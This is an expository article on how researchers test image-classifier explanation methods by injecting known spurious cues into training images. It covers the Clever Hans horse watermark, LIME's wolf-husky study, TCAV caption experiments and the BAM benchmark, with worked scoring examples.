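# Injected biases in image datasets as a test of explanation methods

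## Why testing an explanation requires a known cue

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as horse and car, or tumour and no tumour. Its developers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. No one specifies what a horse looks like, so the classifier can come to rely on anything in the pictures that helps predict the label, including features that no person would accept as a reason. Engineers look for such features with explanation methods, which are procedures for identifying what a trained classifier based its output on.

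Researchers test whether these explanation methods work by planting a misleading feature in the training images and checking whether the explanation reveals it. This feature, called an injected cue, predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The idea comes from datasets that already contained such cues by accident.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known accidental case involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns in several areas of the picture and feeds the summaries to a linear rule. On horses, their average precision, which rewards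 ranking true horse pictures above the rest, was almost equal, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Over all 20 categories the network led by 72.12% to 59.99%, so in hindsight the Fisher vector classifier's result on horses looks too good.

The Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on a copyright tag that appeared at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The photographs were collected by an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tag through layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a classifier and divides its output score among the pixels. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted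 the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the output changed to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

Nobody noticed the tag for almost a decade. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and also carried the tags, so a high score gave no warning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often share the accidental correlations of the training set, and that accuracy then overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere. The problem is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found in the early 1900s that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know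 the answer, because he was reading the questioner's posture.

The neural network in the horse study relied on an accidental cue, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that the programmers had added to make pictures square. Such cues can affect newer networks too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell from 85.0% to 80.5% on truck pictures when the experimenters put a logo on each one. The cue can even be invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the training pictures of ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, so that the JPEG settings predicted the category. The stronger they made this link, the more a picture's compression interfered with the network's recognition of its content.

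### The kinds of explanation

Most tests concern saliency maps, which score every pixel by its importance to the output. The methods that produce these maps compute different things. The gradient method measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this measurement over many noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less grainy. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that the pixel scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the two images. Guided Backpropagation sends the gradient back through the network layer by layer and discards negative values on the way.

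Grad-CAM works at a late layer, where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid of perhaps 7 by 7 cells. It weights the layer's activations by their effect on the class score, sums them and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. LIME hides random patches, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory to score each patch by its average contribution to the output across possible combinations of patches.

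All of these are mathematical properties of the classifier. Calling them "importance" is a further step, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that this step needs justification.

Explanations can also take forms other than marking pixels in the input picture. A concept score measures how strongly a concept, such as stripes, pushes a classifier towards a class. The user has to name the concept and supply examples of it. Training-image ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced the output for a given test picture. A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a picture that receives a different output, and the changes indicate what mattered. A language model can also describe what a classifier, or the language model itself, is doing.

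### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pressed this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and researchers who work on images have adopted it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion can only measure plausibility, because people who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. Explanations in words are especially prone to this problem because a text generator that learns from explanations written by people will produce plausible text that may not be faithful.

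Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, because explanations simplify, and they call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, gives a usable definition, in which a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Saliency maps can look right and carry almost no information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. This destroyed what the network had learned, yet the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Guided Backpropagation as close to an edge detector. It traces the outline of a bird however the network uses the bird,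 and a person would see that outline as a good reason for the answer "bird".

Explanations can also become more plausible while the network's behaviour changes little. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and injected one of three cues: a coloured square, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained networks with a penalty for saliency outside the garment. The penalty raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on images that showed only the garment raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the saliency maps less.

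### Why ordinary photographs cannot settle it

Suppose a saliency map for a horse picture highlights the horse. The map is right if the classifier relies on the horse, but the same map would be wrong if the classifier relied on the tag in the corner. A map that highlights the corner is also ambiguous, because either the classifier is bad and the map correctly shows it, or the classifier is sound and the map is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the classifier relies on, which nobody knows for ordinary data.

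A common way round this has been to treat the human expectation as the correct answer. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest pixel falls on the labelled object or within 15 pixels of it. Accuracy is the share of hits. A hit can prove little, because the paper's own baseline of always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photographs. Gradient maps scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, depending on the network. The centre scored only 27.7% on the more crowded pictures of the COCO collection, so part of the problem is that photographers put objects in the middle.

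Even on crowded pictures, the pointing game mixes up the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects baseball bats by the presence of a hitter and a glove. A correct map would mark the hitter and the glove, and the pointing game would count it as a miss. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, make the same point with X-rays in which every tumour case has a small cross at the bottom. Users would call a map that marks the cross bad, although it is correct. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal that the classifier uses something unexpected.

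Researchers can also test a map without human judges, by hiding the pixels it marks as important and checking whether the output falls. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that needs only one of two features. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly counts that feature as useless. The result also depends on the size of the hidden patches and what replaces them. Some versions of the test are easy to fool. Domeniconi and colleagues built a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and it did about as well as genuine maps on Average Drop, a widely used measure of this type, although a newer measure called ROAD gave it a low score. Domeniconi and colleagues consider the true explanation for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on the inner workings of a network,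 which nobody knows in advance.

The horse study also shows why a known cue is needed. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the tag by removing it, but they knew to remove it only because a map had already highlighted it. If the map had missed the tag, they would not have known to test it, and the failure would have gone unnoticed.

### The test in four steps

An injected cue gives experimenters a known answer to check an explanation against. They inject the cue, train a classifier, add or remove the cue to verify that the classifier relies on it, and only then score the explanation. They can inject the cue with an image editor or by selecting photographs, as was done to train a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

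*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a coloured square pasted into the lower-right corner of some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The experimenters varied the fraction of dogs with a square over 17 values from 0% to 100% and trained a small network from scratch for each. To check that the networks relied on the square, they pasted it onto pictures of ships. As the fraction rose, the networks misclassified more of these ships, and also more of the dogs that lacked a square. The explanation method under test traces an output back to regions of the training pictures, and the share of its attribution that fell on the square also rose. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design for concepts, with a coloured block for each class added to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As the classifiers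 rely more on the block, a good method should give real concepts lower scores.

Testing an explanation requires verifying that the classifier relies on the cue, because a classifier may not use a cue that predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A network trained on them might depend on the stamp, or it might detect cancer by the same signs as a doctor, and an explanation map should mark the stamp only in the first case. Reliance means the degree to which the output changes when someone adds, removes or alters a feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a score with a fixed threshold. A cued model is a classifier shown to rely on the cue, and a clean model is a comparison classifier shown not to. Images are also cued or clean,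 which gives four combinations of model and image.

| Model | Image | What a good explanation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cued | Cued | The cue |
| Cued | Clean | Some sign that this model works differently from the clean one |
| Clean | Cued | Nothing at the cue; importance there is a false alarm |
| Clean | Clean | Whatever the clean model relies on, for comparison |

Many tests use only models trained with the cue and only images that contain it. A method that marks every conspicuous tag, whether or not the model relies on it, would pass such a test. Exposing this flaw requires a model trained without the cue. The hardest case is a model trained with the cue but tested on images without it, because a saliency map then has no cue pixels to mark. An engineer who does not suspect a cue faces this case when the images they inspect happen not to contain one.

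### How to score a map

The cue region is the set of pixels that the cue changes. The simplest score is the share of attribution inside this region, which is the sum of the absolute pixel scores there divided by the sum over the whole image. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the cue region with the set of highest-scoring pixels in the map. It divides the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one.

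In an image of 10 by 10 pixels with a 4-pixel cue, a map that puts 60% of its attribution on the cue has a share of 0.6, whereas a map that spreads its attribution evenly has a share of 0.04. If the first map's 8 highest pixels include all 4 cue pixels, the two sets have 4 pixels in common and 8 in total, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues count a map as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, a threshold they call lenient, so this map just fails. With the 4 highest pixels instead of 8, the same map might reach an IoU of 1, so an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off. The map would also fail the pointing game if a single pixel outside the cue had the highest score.

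The same formulas can measure an explanation's plausibility or its faithfulness, depending on the region used for comparison. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) computes the pointing game and the share of attribution against the outline of the object. That outline is a human mask, the set of pixels a person would regard as relevant, so the scores measure plausibility. They would measure faithfulness if they were computed against the cue region of a cued model.

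Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two whole images by the brightness, contrast and pattern of their small neighbourhoods, and identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high; two images of random noise scored below 0.00023. They use SSIM to compare a map with the ideal map, which marks only the cue, and to compare the maps of two models. If a cued and a clean model have a high SSIM between their maps on clean images, the maps are nearly the same, so an engineer who sees only those maps has no reason to suspect the cued model.

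## Wolves on snow and captions on photographs: the first tests

Two early tests with a planted cue measured what people could learn from the explanations. The explanations looked very useful in the first test, but in the second, people did barely better than chance.

### The wolf and husky classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the early layers of Google's pretrained Inception network and fitted a simple linear classifier to the output. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers did not add snow behind a husky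 to check whether the prediction changed, so this is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on snow than an edited image would give. The cue may have been brightness near the lower edge.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten test photographs with the classifier's answers, which were wrong only for a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority view counted.

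| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the explanations may not account for all of it. Students could have suspected the snow from the two mistakes alone, and no comparison group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study with similar husky and wolf pictures that included one group without explanations and another with uninformative ones. The 2016 study also had no clean model, so a student who blames the background out of habit would have been right every time.

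The maps themselves depend on a technical choice. LIME hides patches of similar pixels and fits the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, f(z) is the classifier's output, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of g measure the importance of each patch. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *LIMEtree* that LIME hides a patch by filling it with its own average colour, which hardly changes a patch of uniform colour such as snow, so LIME could underrate the snow's importance. In their example, an off-the-shelf Inception network labelled a picture "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. With all patches but one filled in this way, the probability was still 77%. With black filling instead, the top answer became "Siberian husky".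 They did not test the wolf classifier, and this error would have made the snow harder to find, so it does not account for the students' answers.

LIME cannot represent some cues. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME explains a prediction in terms of which patches of the image are visible or hidden, and this cannot capture a tint that covers the whole image.

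The same paper also describes an experiment closer to the four-step test, in which Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, and in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then looked for pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. A simulated user read explanations, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them and chose the classifier with fewer suspect predictions. The user chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with a method that removed the most influential words one at a time. However, the simulated user could always recognise an artificial feature, which a person inspecting real data cannot do.

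### How TCAV computes a concept score

LIME marks patches, and people have to work out what the patches have in common. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a concept score called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which instead starts with a concept that the user names. For the concept "stripes" and the class "zebra", TCAV works as follows.

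1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
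4. For each zebra picture x, the user computes the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activations, and takes its dot product with v. The result, S(x), is the rate at which the zebra output rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In symbols, with f(x) for the activations and h for the function that turns them into the zebra output:

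S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | Yes |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | No |

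The score is 3/4, or 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every picture towards the class, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so picture B contributes as much as picture A even though B's sensitivity is a tenth of A's.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a CAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test.

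### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

To test the score against a known answer, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each at a different level of noise, meaning the chance that a random word replaces the correct caption. At 30% noise, for example, a picture of a cab has a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead of "cab". One sentence of the paper defines noise the other way round, but the paper's examples follow this meaning.

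They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself, and if it fell, the network had depended on the caption. They call this an approximate ground truth. It is only approximate because a network that had learned both features would still do well without captions, yet a misleading caption might change its answer. Testing the networks on photographs with the wrong caption, such as a cucumber labelled "cab", would have checked for this.

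When classifying cabs, the networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption at every noise level, even at 0% noise, where the caption alone was enough to predict every training label. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption and others on the photograph, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise level. An injected cue can therefore predict the label perfectly without being the network's main cue, and how much networks rely on it can differ between classes in the same dataset.

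The concept scores followed this pattern. The experimenters built one CAV from the pictures of each class and another from captions, shuffling the remaining pixels so that only the words were intact. The image concept's score was high throughout for cabs. For cucumbers, it rose with the noise, as did accuracy on caption-free photographs. This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two features correctly when the user already has both in mind, but it is no evidence that TCAV would have helped anyone discover the captions, because the experimenters supplied that concept themselves.

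### People reading the saliency maps

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also showed saliency maps of these networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used only the networks with 0% and 100% noise, and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant did six tasks about one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the image and the caption each were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

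The maps conveyed the more important feature correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the two features or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs at 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied more on the photograph. At 100% noise, where the captions were random words, they saw no clear difference. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

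The experiment doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people misread correct ones. Participants had to compare a thin strip of text with the rest of the picture by eye, and a caption could look bright even if its pixels held only a small share of the total attribution. Measuring the share of attribution inside the caption, as later tests do for other cues, would have distinguished these cases. The comparison with TCAV is also uneven. TCAV produced a number for each of the two features, whereas participants had to estimate both from pictures, and nobody tested whether people draw the right conclusions from TCAV scores.

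### Why the two studies disagree

In the wolf study, students could succeed by mentioning snow or the background among their ideas, and the study had no way to penalise them for being too suspicious. In the caption study, participants had to decide which of two visible features mattered more. For cabs, the conspicuous feature, the caption, was the wrong answer, so participants who blamed it made an error close to a false alarm.

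The two studies also differed in their participants and materials. The students knew about misleading correlations from their courses, and the classifier's two mistakes among the ten photographs suggested that it was using the snow. The crowd workers needed no such training to take part. LIME shows a few whole patches and greys out the rest, which is easier to read than a map with a value for every pixel. The results are compatible, because the snow study tested one obvious cue with 27 participants, while the caption study tested two map types on three classes. Explanations may help people confirm a cue they half suspect without showing them how much a network relies on it.

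### How much concept scores vary

TCAV looked like the better detector in the caption experiment, but its score depends on which random pictures the user samples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may test the same concept on the same network twice, get 0.7 and then 0.5, and conclude first that the concept matters and then that it does not.

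Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments with several image networks, and with models for text and tables, agreed with the proof. In most settings, however, the variance of the score stopped falling. They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny turn of the CAV flips its sign.

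The four zebra pictures show how a sensitivity can flip sign. If a new random sample turns the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), an angle of about 16 degrees, the sensitivities become 2.2, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2. Picture C's sensitivity has changed sign, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. With more random pictures, the CAV would turn less, but a sensitivity very close to zero could still flip.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) disagree in *α-TCAV*, because smaller samples make each CAV noisier. This noise pulls the average towards 0.5, so a weak but real influence looks more neutral than it is. They prefer to compute one CAV from all the pictures and to replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth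 curve, on which a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5. In the zebra example, with the standard normal curve, the smooth score is 0.61 before the CAV turns and 0.63 after. On a collection of bird photographs, a version of this score tuned to match the average of five runs had a lower variance than that average. The choice of method matters most when a model relies only weakly on a cue, because averaging small runs could hide that reliance.

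Neither remedy helps if the CAV represents the wrong thing. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect 148 concepts, such as "horse", in the activations of a standard network. For each concept, they then trained a second classifier, using as positive examples only pictures without the concept that the first classifier had wrongly accepted. These second classifiers still detected their concepts with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar scenes, was only 0.44. Much of what an ordinary CAV captures may therefore be the concept's usual surroundings. In the wolf study, a CAV for "snow" might represent any bright ground.

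This can produce a false alarm that is stable from run to run. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to detect striped triangles. "Red" received a high TCAV score although the class was not defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably did not need the colour. Instead, the CAV for "red" had become similar to the CAV for "triangle". The significance test does not catch this error, because it removes only concepts with no consistent effect, and "red" had a consistent effect through its similarity to "triangle".

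The choice of layer also affects the result. In another network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to make a class more likely at one layer and less likely at the next, although linear classifiers could detect crosses well at both. Such complete disagreement occurred in 5.5% of cases on the coloured shapes and 2.1% on ImageNet. Nicolson and colleagues advise computing CAVs at several layers and checking which other concepts a CAV resembles.

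A high score for "hospital tag" is therefore a reason to edit the tag out of some images and see whether the output changes. A score near 0.5 does not rule out that the network relies on the tag, because scores are least stable for weak concepts. Adebayo and colleagues later tried concept scores as a detector on X-rays. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a way to use a CAV without counting signs, which is to rank medical images by how closely their activations match the CAV of a known artefact. Human annotators can then check the likeliest cases first and correct wrong labels, and the developers can compute the CAV again from the cleaner data.

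## Objects pasted onto scenes, and birds and dogs on swapped backgrounds

In the caption study, people judged saliency maps by eye. Two later experiments scored the maps numerically and used whole objects and backgrounds as cues instead of a strip of text. Been Kim, who led the caption study, worked on both.

### Ten objects on ten scenes

BAM, short for Benchmarking Attribution Methods, is a set of pictures, trained networks and measures. Yang and Kim (2019) introduced it in *BIM*, under that earlier name. They cut objects such as dogs out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions onto scenes such as bamboo forests, scaling each object to between a third and a half of the scene. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene gave 100 combinations and 100,000 pictures. The original scene photographs contained none of the ten objects, as the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*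 (2022) notes.

Every picture has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained two copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, one on the object labels and the other on the scene labels. Each object appears equally often in each scene, so neither helps predict the other. In a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, the dog should therefore affect the object network's prediction but not the scene network's.

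Yang and Kim checked this by removing the feature that each network should ignore. The object network scored 91.1% on the full pictures and 93.1% when grey replaced the scene. The scene network scored 94.0% on the full pictures, and removing the objects changed this by less than two points. In another check, each network received only the feature it should ignore, and both scored just under 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. Any network would score about 10% on that check, because a dog on a grey background contains no information about the missing scene, so the evidence that the networks ignore the right feature comes from the removal check.

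### Why BAM claims only relative importance

Yang and Kim ask only whether a method gives the dog more importance in a network that depends on it than in a network that does not. They point out that if the test instead required a score of zero for the dog in the scene network, a useless method that gives every pixel zero would pass. Methods also use different scales, so a value of 0.3 may be high for one and low for another. The first version of the paper had "ground truth" in its title, and the later version has "relative feature importance" instead.

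BAM can also vary how much the dog matters in smaller steps. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to the pictures of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The classes with dogs always included bamboo forest. A dog identifies the scene if only bamboo forests contain dogs, rules out half the classes if five contain them, and rules out none if all ten do.

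The first network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without one, while the last recognised 95% and 93%. Several of the networks in between still lost about 20 points when the dog was removed. The number of classes with dogs is therefore only a rough guide to how much a network relies on them, and the measured loss of accuracy is a better one.

### Three measures

All three measures start from the average attribution inside the outline of the object, where f is the network and x the picture:

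g(f, x) = (sum of the pixel scores inside the outline) / (number of pixels inside the outline)

Yang and Kim count only positive pixel scores and only pictures that the network classifies correctly.

The model contrast score compares two networks on the same pictures. Here f₁ is a network that needs the object and f₂ one that does not:

MCS = average of g(f₁, x) − average of g(f₂, x)

The input dependence rate uses the scene network alone. It compares each picture with a copy that lacks the object. The object hides part of the scene, which the network does use, so the attribution in that area should be lower when the object is there:

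IDR = share of pairs in which g(f, x with object) < g(f, x without object)

The input independence rate tests whether a map stays the same when the output does. A search procedure starts from a picture of a dog and adjusts it until adding it to a scene hardly changes the network's output, while keeping it visible. With δ for this patch and t for the largest change that counts as negligible, which Yang and Kim set at 10%:

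IIR = share of pictures in which |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t

Suppose a dog covers four pixels. The object network's map gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.75, and the scene network's map gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. The model contrast for this picture is the difference, 0.55. Without the dog, the same pixels show bamboo, and their average in the scene network's map is 0.4. The pair counts as correct for the input dependence rate because the average is lower with the dog than without it. If a specially adjusted dog patch raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5, the change is 25% and the picture fails the independence test. A rise to 0.43, or 7.5%, would pass.

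The measures detect different faults. A method that assigned 0.5 to every pixel of every picture would have a perfect input independence rate, because its maps would never change. Its model contrast would be zero, and so would its input dependence rate, since the attribution would never be lower with the object than without it.

### How the methods scored

Yang and Kim tested TCAV and a range of saliency methods, including two that build on methods already described. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. TCAV produces one score for a whole class, so the two measures that compare individual pictures do not apply to it.

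| Method | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Best | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Grad-CAM | Close second | One of the best two | One of the best two |
| Gradient | Below SmoothGrad | One of the best two | One of the best two |
| SmoothGrad | Third | Behind the best two | Behind the best two |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation | Below SmoothGrad | Behind the best two | Behind the best two |

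Across the ten scene networks, the TCAV and Grad-CAM scores for the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy when the dog was removed. The scores from the other methods changed much less. Those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps even when every scene class contained dogs. This agrees with the earlier finding that its maps change little when a network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

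The independence test produced the most false positives. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch a much higher attribution in over 80% of pictures, although the network's output barely changed. Yang and Kim suspect that the cause is the common practice of multiplying an explanation by the picture. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both do this, so a bright patch can raise their scores whether or not the network uses it.

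Some of these false alarms may be correct attributions. The search procedure only requires the patch to leave the output unchanged overall. One part of the dog could push the output up while another part pushes it down by the same amount, and the network would be using both. Because Yang and Kim discard negative scores, a map that correctly showed both effects would still appear to show an increase in importance. The model contrast score does not have this problem, and it also gives the clearest ranking.

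### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small eight-layer network to tell birds from dogs in pictures whose backgrounds predicted the label perfectly. They cut the animals out of about 5,000 pictures of each class, then placed all the birds on sky and all the dogs on a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly with the animals in place, and also 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo.

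Adebayo and colleagues concluded from this that a correct map should mark the background. They scored 15 saliency methods by the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and two masks, averaged over 190 pictures. The strict mask gives every background pixel full importance and the animal none. They made the relaxed mask by running each method on the empty background and multiplying the resulting map by the strict mask.

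| | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen of the methods | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues interpret both sets of scores as evidence that the methods detect the background cue. The relaxed mask is a lenient standard, though, because it depends on the method's own output. If a method gives a bamboo pixel 0.1 on the empty background, the relaxed mask's value there is also 0.1, whereas the strict mask's is 1. A method that always returned a blank map would match its relaxed mask exactly and score 1. A filter that traced edges without using the network would also score well, since it would draw the same bamboo stalks with or without the dog and differ from its relaxed mask only around the dog.

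The choice of mask matters a lot, since VarGrad came second to last on the strict mask and first on the relaxed one. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the picture, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares the SmoothGrad values. Both tend to leave a few bright points on a dark map. That probably explains the scores, because such a map is much closer to a mask made from another dark map than to one that is bright across the whole background.

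A low score on the strict mask also doesn't prove that a method failed. A network can recognise bamboo from a few stalks, and a faithful map would then leave most of the background dark. Scoring against the strict mask assumes that the network uses every background pixel equally, which nobody checked.

### Conspicuous cues and clean networks

The mask scores cover only the network trained with the cue, so they cannot show whether the maps would have marked sky and bamboo without it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different cue in *Feature salience*. They trained one group of networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, a second group with it on half of each, and a third group without watermarks. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its score for ranking dogs above cats, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing,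 fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training accounted for at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark, and the maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

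This also weakens the famous horse example, because one of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings that had revealed the copyright tag. Editing the horse and car pictures showed that the classifier relied on the tag, but the map may have highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous.

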